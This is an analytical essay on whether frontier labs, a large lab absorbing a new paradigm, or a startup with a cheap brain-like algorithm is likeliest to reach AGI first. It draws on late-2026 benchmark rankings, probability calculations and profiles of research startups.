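
These methods rely heavily on data from one company, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The full model's date is also fragile. It moves later if the runs must also match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because that estimate implies that AI's contribution grew more slowly than in the typical run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that timelines should shorten but puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%. Unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised, though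 not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

The group's assessments of its own forecast are another reason for caution. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July. By November the group put AI's acceleration of research five months ahead of the scenario. Both assessments could be right, since they measure different things, but if one assessment can bring a forecast forward this much, another could push it back.

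The model is little help in predicting who wins, because it represents "the leading AI company", whichever that is, and doesn't estimate each lab's odds. It also has no separate event for a change of route. It treats software progress as a stream of gains, so a new idea could enter only as an unusually large gain, and the leading company would benefit. The model therefore can't represent a startup that finds a better route and keeps it secret.

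The November forecast still affects who is likely to finish first, because its date leaves other routes so little time. In the earlier timing example, most early arrivals of human-level AI came through LLMs. Anyone who accepts the forecast should therefore favour the large labs, though they learn almost nothing from it about which large lab will win.

### Who is ahead in late 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each point to a comparison that put it first. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists Anthropic's model first out of 74, with 65 points on an index that combines tests of coding, science, knowledge work and general ability. Kan and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx but called it bad at software engineering, a weakness that would matter if automated research decides the race. In Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous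 answers, Google had the top three models. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) gives Gemini 4 Carbon 1,527 points for the week of 16 to 22 November and puts Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1,503. On the usual scale for such ratings, that gap means users would prefer Carbon in only about 53% of direct comparisons.

First place on the Artificial Analysis index moved from Anthropic to Google and back during the autumn. The September score comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026), and the late-October scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

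| Date in 2026 | Model in first place | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 66 (older version of the index) |
| 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 59 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |

OpenAI was never first on these dates, but GPT-6 Astra was one point behind on 27 October. Google had been much further back, but a single release returned it to the top three labs. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) records that Argon, released to selected users on 30 September, scored 23 points more than Google's previous non-Flash model.

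The choice of tests affects the scores about as much as the models do. On 30 September, Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53. Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of its index, on which Argon scored 50 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Artificial Analysis (2026) had already changed the tests once in early September, so Fable 5.1's score of 66 at the top of the table doesn't mean it was better than Fable 5.2.

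The new version also made Chinese models appear further behind. Most of the best ones are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. The highest-scoring Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46 on 27 October, 12 points behind the leader, but its developer had not yet released the weights. The best models that people could download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32. That put them 26 points behind the leader, whereas the open-weight gap on the previous version had been only 3 points. The new version relies more on private tests, which are harder for developers to prepare for. That may explain some of the change, but the tasks are also different, and Kimi K3.1 Pro still came first on one of the nine tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0. In Arena, the best Chinese model was the older Kimi K3, in 22nd place with 1,488 points, so users would prefer it to Gemini 4 Carbon about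 44% of the time.

None of these comparisons includes labs' internal models. As Mowshowitz points out, someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI or Google has better internal models. Even at Anthropic, outsiders learn about progress late. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

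### How the frontrunner could lose on its own route

Even if LLMs are enough and we somehow know the labs' true order, a lab with a short lead could easily be overtaken. In an invented example, the frontrunner is expected to reach AGI two months before each of two rivals, and each lab's actual date varies independently around its expected date, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of four months. The frontrunner then finishes first about 48% of the time, compared with 33% if it had no lead. Its chance falls to 38% if the standard deviation is a year, and rises to 77% if the standard deviation stays at four months but the lead is six months.

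Only luck that affects individual labs, such as a failed training run or an unexpected discovery, can change the order in which they finish. If AGI turns out to be harder than everyone thought, all three labs are late and the order stays the same. A forecaster can therefore be very unsure of the date and fairly sure of the winner, but only if the lead is longer than the delay that a setback could cause one lab alone. The autumn's changes in first place suggest that the lead isn't that long.

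Rivals can also copy the leader's work. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks that part of its lead is information a competitor could use. Lifland and colleagues expect that if a company trains an SAR soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. A thief would still need enough chips to run the stolen model.

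Chips could also decide the order among the large labs. Again for illustration, AI might multiply the frontrunner's research labour by ten and a rival's by only six, while the rival has twice as much computing power for experiments. Under Cotra's formula, the frontrunner's software progress would rise to √10, or 3.2 times the old rate, and the rival's to √12, or 3.5 times, so the lab with the worse model would be improving faster.

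It is unclear how soon labs will run into such limits. A discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, gives the example of a researcher who spends half their time on work other than coding. If AI cut coding time to zero but couldn't help with the rest, the researcher's output could only double. AI does seem to be helping with more than code, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how well the chips are keeping pace.

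Safety reviews and governments could change the order too, depending on what they delay. When OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra for more safety tests, the model reached customers later, but a lab can keep using an unreleased model for its own research. A halt to training or internal use is more serious. With leads this short, a lab that stopped alone for a few months could easily lose first place.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down, and Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If all the large labs stopped together, their ranking might not change. But a pause that covered only very large training runs would let researchers continue on routes that need less computing power, and would give them the time that, according to the November forecast, they don't have.

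## The view that a new idea is needed and the large labs will absorb it

Most of the case for expecting the large labs to absorb a new route comes from Scott Alexander's May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, though he wrote it to answer a different question. Some people argue that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far off to worry about. Alexander grants the need for a new paradigm for the sake of argument, but disputes that conclusion.

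He claims that an idea as big as the LLM could turn up within a few years, and that large labs could then give it enormous computing power almost at once because they have already scaled up. If LLMs stop improving first, he says, the labs will try the proposals they already have until something works.

### How soon the next idea could come

Alexander gets his dates from Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. He applies it to the wait since the previous big advance.

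The rule follows from assuming that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between one advance and the next. If the last advance came t years ago, the next one arrives within s years only if the whole gap is no longer than t + s. In that case, at least a fraction t/(t + s) of the gap is already over. Since that fraction is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance is:

P(next advance within s years) = 1 − t/(t + s) = s/(t + s)

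The transformer and the LLM date from 2017, nine years before the essay. With t = 9, the chance of another advance that big is 3/12, or 25%, within three years and 50% within nine. Modern deep learning dates from 2010, so t = 16, and the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs an idea this big should give a 25% chance that the idea will appear in the next three to five years, which is about as long as people who believe in LLMs expect AGI to take.

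With t = 9, the formula also gives a 31% chance that the next idea takes more than 20 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 81. Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than the formula implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI will soon add to it.

A lot depends on which past advance starts the clock. The table applies the formula to the other entries on Alexander's list as well.

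| Last advance of the required size | Years ago | Chance of another within 3 years | Chance reaches 25% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | 5% | 20 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 5.3 years |
| Transformer and LLM (2017) | 9 | 25% | 3 years |
| Human feedback (2022) | 4 | 43% | 1.3 years |
| Reasoning at run time (2024) | 2 | 60% | 8 months |

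The bottom row fits the view that continual learning is a refinement on the scale of run-time reasoning, and the top row fits the view that the brain relies on a principle that deep learning lacks altogether. The formula doesn't determine which view is right, but the choice between them affects the result more than anything else in the calculation.

The rule also relies only on the current gap and ignores how long earlier gaps lasted. In 1970, three years after the first entry in the table, it would have given even odds of another advance by 1973, but the next one on the list came in 2010. Another method is to count arrivals. Four of Alexander's entries are at least as big as the LLM, if we date the first neural networks to about 1957. That makes three arrivals in the 69 years since the first, or one every 23 years. At a constant rate, the chance of another is 12% within three years and 32%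 within nine.

Those figures are probably too low, since few people worked on neural networks for most of that period. But they are a reason to treat Alexander's 25% as the optimistic end of a range. They also apply only if one idea is enough. If AGI needs two, and each independently has a 50% chance of arriving within nine years, the chance of having both by then is 25%.

### Computing power and stored proposals

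Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, its first big commercial success. Alexander's second claim rests on his view that developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they wouldn't have to do again. If someone found a new method in 2030, a large lab willing to bet on it could soon train a model the size of a human brain.

This view is right about chips but not necessarily about data. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model startup Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", comparable to OpenAI's language model of 2019. Improving them takes a lot more video, ideally filmed from a person's own viewpoint during ordinary tasks, and there is no ready supply of such video comparable to the text on the web. Startups are paying people to cook and do laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads. Even a lab with the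 world's biggest data centre would have to wait for the footage or find a method that doesn't need it.

Alexander's third claim, about stored proposals, is harder to assess. He expects "a few months of confusion" after scaling stalls, and then progress at the old rate. This requires that the right proposal already exists and that the labs can recognise it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects AGI to use a brain-like algorithm, gives reasons to doubt both in *Foom & Doom 1*. There are dozens of theories about what the layers of the human cortex do. They contradict one another, and the simulations based on them are toy models with no practical use. He thinks the essential idea is still undiscovered after decades of work. If so, the labs could spend years going through existing proposals without finding it.

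The first and third claims also describe different situations. If nobody has had the idea yet, the wait is the one Lindy's Law is meant to estimate, and a few months is far too short. If somebody has already had it, Lindy's Law doesn't apply, and the wait lasts until a lab takes the idea seriously.

### From dates to winners

Alexander's conclusion about when AGI will arrive does not depend on a large lab getting there first. AGI would arrive just as soon if a startup had the idea and rented the chips. To forecast from his argument that today's leaders will finish first, one must also assume that they will recognise the idea and adopt it in time.

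How much time they have depends on how far their resources speed up the work. Suppose a startup with a promising result would need D years to turn it into AGI. A large lab would do the same work m times as fast but starts a years later. The lab finishes first if a + D/m is less than D, which means that:

a < D × (1 − 1/m)

In an invented example, if the startup needs four years and the lab works four times as fast, the lab can start almost three years late and still win. If the startup needs only one year, the lab has to start within nine months. If the method uses so little computing power that the lab is only 1.25 times as fast, the lab has to start within about ten months in the four-year case and ten weeks in the one-year case. Byrnes's own scenario, with very little computing power and at most two years of work, is close to the worst case for absorption.

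In an April 2026 interview transcribed by Versolexis, Demis Hassabis said that open-source developers usually need about six months to work out and reproduce the ideas behind the leading models. A large lab could presumably copy ideas at least as quickly. But those developers are working within a familiar route, and they can already see from a released model that the ideas work. A startup with no product reveals much less to its rivals.

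### What Hassabis thinks is missing

In another April interview, Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis put the odds that one or two big ideas are still missing at "about 50-50". He first said he was "pretty sure" that large-scale pre-training, human feedback and chains of thought would be part of the final design. He then listed continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, and consistency across tasks as unsolved. If no big idea is missing, scaling existing techniques with incremental improvements would solve these problems. He said that Google DeepMind works on both possibilities.

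This does not amount to a 50% chance that a new route wins. Hassabis told the interviewer Harry Stebbings in the same month that the only real question is whether LLMs need something added, and that he doesn't expect anything to replace them. An added idea may or may not change how the system gets most of its ability. Even if it does, the system would still include an LLM, which favours the large labs. Hassabis's doubts are therefore much less of a threat to today's leaders than LeCun's.

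He also thinks they favour his own company. By his count, Google's research groups and DeepMind made about 90% of the breakthroughs behind modern AI, including the transformer and AlphaGo. If any are still missing, he told Stebbings, "I would back us to make those breakthroughs". He expects labs that can invent new algorithms to gain a growing advantage as existing ideas yield less. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and his best example, the transformer, also weakens his case, because Google invented it but OpenAI turned it into ChatGPT. Google's record is better evidence that it will have the next idea than that it will be the first to exploit it fully.

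Hassabis's forecast for AGI has moved closer since April, when he expected it in about 2030. In May he told Axios that it could arrive within four years, which *DeepMind CEO* (2026) attributes to his growing confidence that the industry has found the right technical path. By October he was saying two to three years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). On 3 December, soon after moving from chief executive of Google DeepMind to chairman, he told an audience at MIT that current systems still lack consistency and originality, according to 虎嗅网's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026). Given his forecast, he must expect researchers to close these gaps quickly.

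His odds and Alexander's can be combined as an illustration. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AGI needs no further big idea, and a 25% chance of finding that idea within three years if it is needed. The chance that the necessary ideas exist within three years is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 62.5%. A new idea is needed in only a fifth of those cases, so people who share both men's views should expect that an early AGI would probably come from today's methods.

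### What the large labs are doing about it

Alexander's claim that the large labs "won't risk pursuing" new paradigms while LLMs keep improving is too strong. Google DeepMind announced at the start of 2025 that it would build very large models that simulate the world. One result is Genie 3, which turns a written description into a realistic scene. Transformer reports that an AI agent can walk and jump in the scene for a few minutes but can't do much else. Meta later hired Tim Brooks, who had led DeepMind's effort, and Microsoft is working on models that generate video-game environments in real time.

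Hassabis told Y Combinator that Google's researchers are also returning to the company's older work on reinforcement learning. They are trying ideas from AlphaGo and AlphaZero again at a larger scale, including Monte Carlo tree search, a way of looking ahead through possible moves. They are also working on continual learning, as he says all the leading labs are. Developers now mostly put everything the model might need into its context window, the text or other input it can consult at one time. Hassabis calls this "duct tape". A window of a million tokens holds only about 20 minutes of live video, and finding the right memory in a larger one would still take computation. He would like something closer to sleep, in which the brain replays the day's important events and works them into what it already knows.

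Most of Google's work on alternatives is connected to Gemini, its main LLM. Genie, for example, runs on top of it. This approach is sensible if Hassabis is right that the missing ideas will be additions to LLMs, but the work would be less useful if the winning system had no LLM.

A missing idea could also change the order among the large labs. At a June event in Cannes, Hassabis doubted that models which improve themselves only through text and code would reach AGI, according to AI科技大本营's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026). The article gives Anthropic's Mythos as an example of such a model. Hassabis thinks intelligence must include understanding the physical world, which is why Google invests so much in video. If he is right, Google is better placed than a ranking by coding ability would suggest.

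OpenAI's clearest move was to hire Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper. He was co-leading Gemini when he announced his departure on 17 June 2026. 虎嗅网's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026) reports that Mark Chen made him head of architecture research. His job is to look for new architectures and keep improving the transformer, according to 龙玥's *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI*, which cites The Information. The Next Web's *Google’s Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* notes that neither company has said much more about the job.

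A new architecture isn't a new route by itself, but it could lead to one if it gave a model a memory that changes during use and the model came to learn most of what it knows through that memory. So the hire shows that OpenAI is looking beyond the transformer, but not necessarily beyond LLMs.

Shazeer's career also shows how large labs can absorb expertise by hiring. He left Google in 2021 and co-founded the startup Character.AI. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring him back with a team of his researchers, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026). He stayed for less than two years before leaving for OpenAI, another large lab. That move may matter a lot for Google's odds against OpenAI, but it didn't improve the odds for newcomers.

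### Why a successful lab might be late

The main objection to the view that large labs will absorb a new idea is that a lab earning money from one route has reasons to neglect another. New methods usually start out worse than LLMs and have no customers, while chips and engineers assigned to the next LLM bring in revenue within months.

Hassabis told Y Combinator that no lab has enough spare computing power to build two different frontier models at full size. He was explaining why Google doesn't make a separate open model at that scale, but the same limit applies to a new route. The labs have the chips that Alexander counts on, but they are using them for LLMs. A lab can run small experiments with a new method, but to develop it at full scale, it would have to slow work on its main product while its rivals continued with theirs.

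A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out a commercial drawback of continual learning. If a model learned on the job at each customer's office, every customer would end up with a different version, and all of them would have to start again when the developer released a better base model a couple of months later. A lab could reasonably decide that continual learning isn't worth the trouble while base models keep improving so quickly.

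Shazeer saw this kind of hesitation at Google. Before ChatGPT, he wanted the company to release a chatbot called Meena and predicted that such systems could replace search. 虎嗅网 reports that Google refused because of the safety risks, and he left. The delay helped OpenAI get ahead, but Google had time to recover because the race went on for years after ChatGPT. It might not have had time if the new method had gone from first success to AGI in one year. In other industries, some past leaders have absorbed new approaches and others have failed to.

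The order of events therefore matters a lot. If LLMs visibly stall before anyone makes a new route work, the large labs will have idle chips and a strong reason to look elsewhere, much as Alexander describes. If LLMs are still improving when a startup makes its discovery, the labs will have to give up something valuable to follow it, and they may wait too long. LLMs' rapid progress in 2026 makes the second case more likely than it seemed in May, at least for discoveries in the next year or two.

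### LLMs that find their own successor

If LLMs can find the new route, a lab could put all its effort into LLMs and still get it, and the labs with the best models would probably get it first. Adam Marblestone, the former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that scaling needn't solve continual learning directly, because a sufficiently good LLM "might invent a way" to solve it. He doubts this will happen soon, since he expects LLMs to find it too hard to think outside the approach that produced them. Lifland and colleagues' November forecast, in contrast, is that AI will outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027.

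Byrnes gives two answers. The first is that LLMs will help researchers find the new paradigm only as other tools do, such as PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, or the preprint server arXiv. He doesn't think LLMs will ever be good enough to work as independent researchers. The second is that he isn't sure he cares who or what makes the discovery, because his concern is the danger that follows it. That is reasonable for someone working on safety, but anyone forecasting the winner has to take a view on who or what will make the discovery.

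The comparison with PyTorch looks weaker than it did when Byrnes made it, because Claude has since contributed to a mathematical proof in a way no software library does. In the same essay, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem that might have a simple solution nobody had found. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Claude, as Understanding AI reported.

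Finding a new learning algorithm could still be harder for an LLM than finding a proof. A computer can check each step of a proof, but a new algorithm may give little sign of being right until it is nearly finished. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to look unimpressive until most of the work is done. Hassabis says researchers have to test a new algorithm at a reasonable scale, because results from small experiments often don't hold at larger scale. He also distinguishes between solving a problem and posing one, and said at MIT that AI can't yet come up with a conjecture as original as Riemann's. Inventing a new route probably takes some of both abilities.

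Even if researchers use LLMs to find the successor to LLMs, those researchers might not work at a large lab, because startups and universities can rent the public models. The large labs' advantage would come from keeping stronger models to themselves and having enough chips to run thousands of experiments at once. That advantage would be greatest if the search needed many large training runs, and much smaller if one good suggestion from a public model were enough.

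## The view that a newcomer could overtake the leaders

The large labs can absorb a new idea only if they notice it in time and their resources help them catch up. Steven Byrnes thinks neither condition will hold. He expects someone to find a learning algorithm so cheap and quick to develop that a small group could take it past human level before the rest of the field paid attention. Several well-funded startups are betting on a milder version of this view by pursuing new routes, and some analysts think China could overtake the United States in a similar way.

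### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes's essay *Foom & Doom 1* appeared in June 2025 with the subtitle "Brain in a box in a basement". Its argument has five steps:

1. A fairly simple algorithm can produce general intelligence, because the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs one.
2. LLMs don't have this algorithm, and no amount of scaling, practice or surrounding software will give it to them.
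3. Anyone who had it could train a human-level system from scratch on roughly one consumer graphics card.
4. Once such a system did anything that looked like progress towards AGI, it would take only 0 to 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence, which figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every domain.
5. That work would last two years at most, and possibly no time at all.

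His evidence for the first claim is biological. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeats of a similar unit, and Byrnes thinks it starts out more or less random and then learns. The instructions for the whole brain have to fit into a fairly small genome. With this one design, people invented farming, computers and rockets, which had little to do with life on the savannah. The same design also lets them learn new jobs. Someone operating an unfamiliar robot by remote control gets much better at it within a few hours. Byrnes expects AGI to work the same way, so nobody would have to gather special data or build a training course for every occupation.

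He doesn't defend the second claim in the essay. His example of what an AGI could do is to found a company and build it to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help. He expects LLMs will never do this, and thinks we'll find out quite soon.

The third claim implies that a human-level system would cost very little to train. OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, mostly in 2022, and Byrnes expects a human-level system to need 1,000 times fewer. He imagines researchers using about ten H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, for a couple of weeks. At full speed, those chips would perform about 10^22 operations in that time, which is roughly consistent with his estimate. A commenter on the essay prices 3 × 10^23 operations at $200,000, so the run would cost about $8,000, and a university group could afford dozens of failed attempts.

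The fourth claim is the most unusual. Byrnes estimates that the *AI 2027* scenario involves millions of person-years of research over the same gap. He thinks LLMs became useful early because they imitate human text, whereas a brain-like system has to build its understanding from scratch and would look useless until it was nearly finished. A team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work in two years, so even his upper figure doesn't require a big organisation.

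Only some of these claims affect who wins. The first two imply that the winning route will be new, but Google could also find the algorithm, or buy the company that found it. If the third is true, owning data centres loses most of its advantage. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence once they knew how. If the last two are true, a large lab would not have enough time to respond.

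Byrnes expects the winning algorithm to be about as obscure, shortly before it succeeds, as probabilistic programming is now. Probabilistic programming, a way of writing programs that reason about uncertainty, has a few commercial uses and some enthusiasts. The developers would have little reason to release a product, because they wouldn't need revenue to buy more chips and their engineers could spend the time improving the system. A forecaster who watches benchmarks, sales and data-centre construction would therefore get no warning. CRA's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) makes the more general point that successors to a dominant approach are often obvious only in retrospect.

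A newcomer would still not be certain to win. Byrnes thinks progress depends on researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results online, where the large labs can read them too. Those labs also employ many researchers, and if chips stopped mattering, a lab's chance of winning would depend on how many of its people were working on the right problem, and on luck. So a forecaster who accepts the whole argument can estimate the probability that a newcomer wins, but has almost no basis for saying which one.

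The new approach may also arrive too late for a newcomer to overtake the leaders. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that it was 5 to 25 years away. If he is right, it adds very little to a newcomer's chances before 2030. If LLMs automate AI research in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues forecast, the brain-like algorithm may not arrive first.

### Objections to a cheap surprise

One objection is that if so powerful an algorithm existed, someone would probably have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive suddenly, years after they became possible. His counterexamples include wheeled suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat and Judea Pearl's simple framework for causal inference, which ended decades of confusion among researchers. These show that a simple idea can stay hidden, but people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex, and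 no comparable effort went into inventing the wheeled suitcase. Their failure fits Byrnes's view that the secret is simple but hard to spot, but it fits equally well with there being no simple secret.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, raised the objection that matters most for the race. He expects crude versions of any new method to come first, and to work only with enormous computing power. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Developers would probably also combine early versions of the method with LLMs. In that case the large labs would still have the advantage, since they own both the clusters and the best LLMs.

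The winner then depends on how inefficient the first working version is. Greenblatt's example is a system that needs 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime. The commenter's figure of $200,000 was for roughly one lifetime of computation, so a single training run would cost about $200 million. A large lab could pay for several runs, a startup with $1 billion could pay for a few, and a university group could not pay for one. If the first version needed only ten lifetimes of computation, a run would cost $2 million and many more groups could compete.

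Byrnes replies that he never claimed the first versions would be good. He claims that a version able to do impressive things *that LLMs can't* would be almost finished, and that a mixture of the new method with imitation would probably do no better than an LLM. In a note from July 2026, he adds that LLMs have kept getting more efficient because they rely on data and computing power, a reliance that brain-like AI wouldn't share. This supports the 30 person-years better than it supports the single graphics card. A large lab could still get there first by running an inefficient version at huge scale, but it would have to believe in an algorithm that didn't yet look impressive.

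Both sides cite game-playing programs. Byrnes notes that getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human was hard and getting it far beyond was easy. Greenblatt estimates that the second stage takes 30 to 300 times as much computation as the first. One version of AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program, went from about the level of the thousandth-best Go player to somewhat better than the best between hours 15 and 40 of its training. Earlier Go and chess programs, however, took many years to pass through the human range. The cost of the extra computation Greenblatt estimates does little to weaken the case that a newcomer could overtake the leaders. If reaching human level really costs $8,000, then 300 times as much is $2.4 million, which a small startup can raise.

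Another commenter supposes that the brain relies on about 20 separate innovations. Evolution improves things in small steps, so each innovation should have been useful by itself. Researchers who found a few of them might then have a weak or expensive AGI and need much more work to find the rest, which would give large labs time to join in. Someone else replied that engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but a person who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Byrnes answers that a system without the essential parts wouldn't be impressive. Either answer could be right, but neither gives much reason to expect 30 person-years rather than 3,000.

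One commenter, who has worked on models of deeper brain regions, disputes that LLMs are missing something found in the cortex. The commenter argues that the cortex seems to build a general predictive model of the world, much as a transformer does, so LLMs may instead lack the equivalent of the regions beneath it. AGI would then be an LLM with some extra parts. Byrnes thinks this is backwards, and that LLM developers already know about the useful mechanisms outside the cortex and use them where they help.

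Since the claims build on one another, even a sympathetic reader can give the whole chain a low probability. For example, someone might give a 40% chance that a new route gets there first, a 30% chance that it is this cheap if it does, and a 50% chance that it is also this quick if both are true. The chance of all three is 6%. One commenter gave about 3% to a similar event, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks, ahead of any larger group. That is a much stricter test than Byrnes's two years, so 3% is too low for his scenario.

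### Startups with a billion dollars

Four startups led by well-known researchers are trying something other than a bigger LLM, or at least say that scaling alone won't be enough. The amounts were reported by mid-2026, except for Safe Superintelligence, whose figure dates from April 2025.

| Company and founder | Technical bet | Money raised | Results | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs, Yann LeCun | World models that predict abstract summaries | Over $1 billion | No product; the best-known robot result comes from LeCun's time at Meta | AI that understands the physical world as a child or animal does |
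| Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver | Reinforcement learning without human data | Over $1 billion | No product | Superintelligence |
| Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever | Undisclosed | About $3 billion | No product | Superintelligence, with nothing on sale before it |
| World Labs, Fei-Fei Li | World models of three-dimensional space | $1 billion in 2026, at a reported valuation of $5 billion | Interactive video and scene generators | Spatial intelligence |

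As of December 2026 none of the four appears to have shown a system that competes with the leading LLMs at general cognitive work, so the case for them still rests on their ideas and their founders' records. The lack of such a system isn't strong evidence against them, because three are young research companies whose founders didn't promise early products.

Not all four are in a race to AGI. Li said in 2024 that she didn't know what the term meant, and her company's work is useful to film-makers, game designers and robot developers whether or not it leads to AGI. LeCun dislikes the term, but he is making a claim about the same goal. He told an audience in Paris in July 2026 that LLMs are useful but won't lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Silver wants to build superintelligence but doesn't say the others will fail. When he launched Ineffable, he wrote that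 language, video and code "are in good hands" without him. Sutskever's company comes closest to a direct challenge, since it was founded only to build superintelligence.

The money makes these startups stronger competitors and Byrnes's scenario less likely. At $8,000 a run, AMI's first funding round would pay for about 125,000 human-level training runs. Its founders presumably expect their work to cost much more than that scenario implies, although startups also tend to raise whatever investors will give them. According to Transformer, Sutskever says the field has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers", which would take far more hardware than a basement project.

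A startup with no customers can use nearly all its computing power for experiments, so it trails the large labs by less in research computing power than in total spending. But if the new method worked and needed a full-scale training run, the startup would have to raise several billion dollars more, and its rivals would learn from its pitch to investors that the method worked.

The number of companies in this field is a poor guide to its prospects. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise funding. Some smaller startups also look less distinctive when their results are compared with those of existing models. Unreasonable Labs, Yuan Cao's neurosymbolic startup, raised $13.5 million and reported that its system had designed a strong, light and flexible 3D-printed sheet with overlapping scales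 like those on a butterfly's wing. Two journalists at Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, which produced files for a similar design that looked passable to them.

### LeCun's predictive architecture

LeCun's JEPA predicts a summary of a scene instead of its pixels. Suppose a camera films a glass near the edge of a table, and the system has to predict the next two seconds. Training works like this:

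1. A network called an encoder turns the video so far into a list of numbers, s(now).
2. An encoder does the same for the video that actually follows, giving s(next).
3. A second network, the predictor, receives s(now), and in some versions a proposed action such as "push left". It outputs a guess at s(next).
4. Training adjusts the networks to shrink the distance between the guess and the real s(next).

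The encoder can drop the reflections in the glass and keep the glass's position and speed. But if it gave every scene the same summary, every prediction would be perfect even though the system had learned nothing. Developers have to prevent this, for example by penalising summaries that vary too little from scene to scene.

The trained system can plan by encoding a picture of the goal, generating several sequences of actions, and using the predictor to estimate where each would lead. It takes the first step of the sequence whose predicted summary is closest to the encoded goal, then observes the result and repeats the process. V-JEPA 2 controlled a robot arm roughly this way, after training on more than a million hours of internet video and only about 62 hours of robot recordings.

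This might avoid two limits of LLMs. The first is that text leaves out most of what a toddler knows about cups, stairs and string. LeCun argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest LLM learns from all the text online. The second limit is in planning, because a system that can predict the results of its actions can compare several plans before it acts. An LLM can also write out alternatives, but it relies on the understanding of cause and effect it picked up from text and practice.

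So far such planning works only for fairly short, specific tasks. AMI hopes to extend it to abstract work, where a goal like "launch in a new market" has to be broken into steps and then smaller steps. That extension would make the approach a route to AGI rather than to better robots, but it is also the part with the least evidence. If it works, LeCun may not keep the advantage for long, because he has described the architecture in public for years and Meta released V-JEPA 2 for others to use. The startup's lead would have to come from details it kept private or from data the large labs couldn't quickly collect.

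World Labs has a related problem with its own models. In a passage quoted by Transformer, the company writes that interactive video generators, including one of its own, show "what a viewer would see, not what is". A generated city may look perfect from above but have errors that appear when someone tries to drive through it. An AI trained in such a city would learn the errors too. Fixing them will probably take better physics and a lot more data. Odyssey, a competitor, has raised $310 million for similar work.

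### Silver's learning from experience

Silver wants AI to learn without a human teacher, and AlphaZero shows how that can work in a game. Its network takes a board position and outputs a set of promising moves and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these to look several moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. The program plays a game against itself this way. Training then adjusts the network so that its suggested moves are closer to those the search selected, and its estimates are closer to the actual result. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

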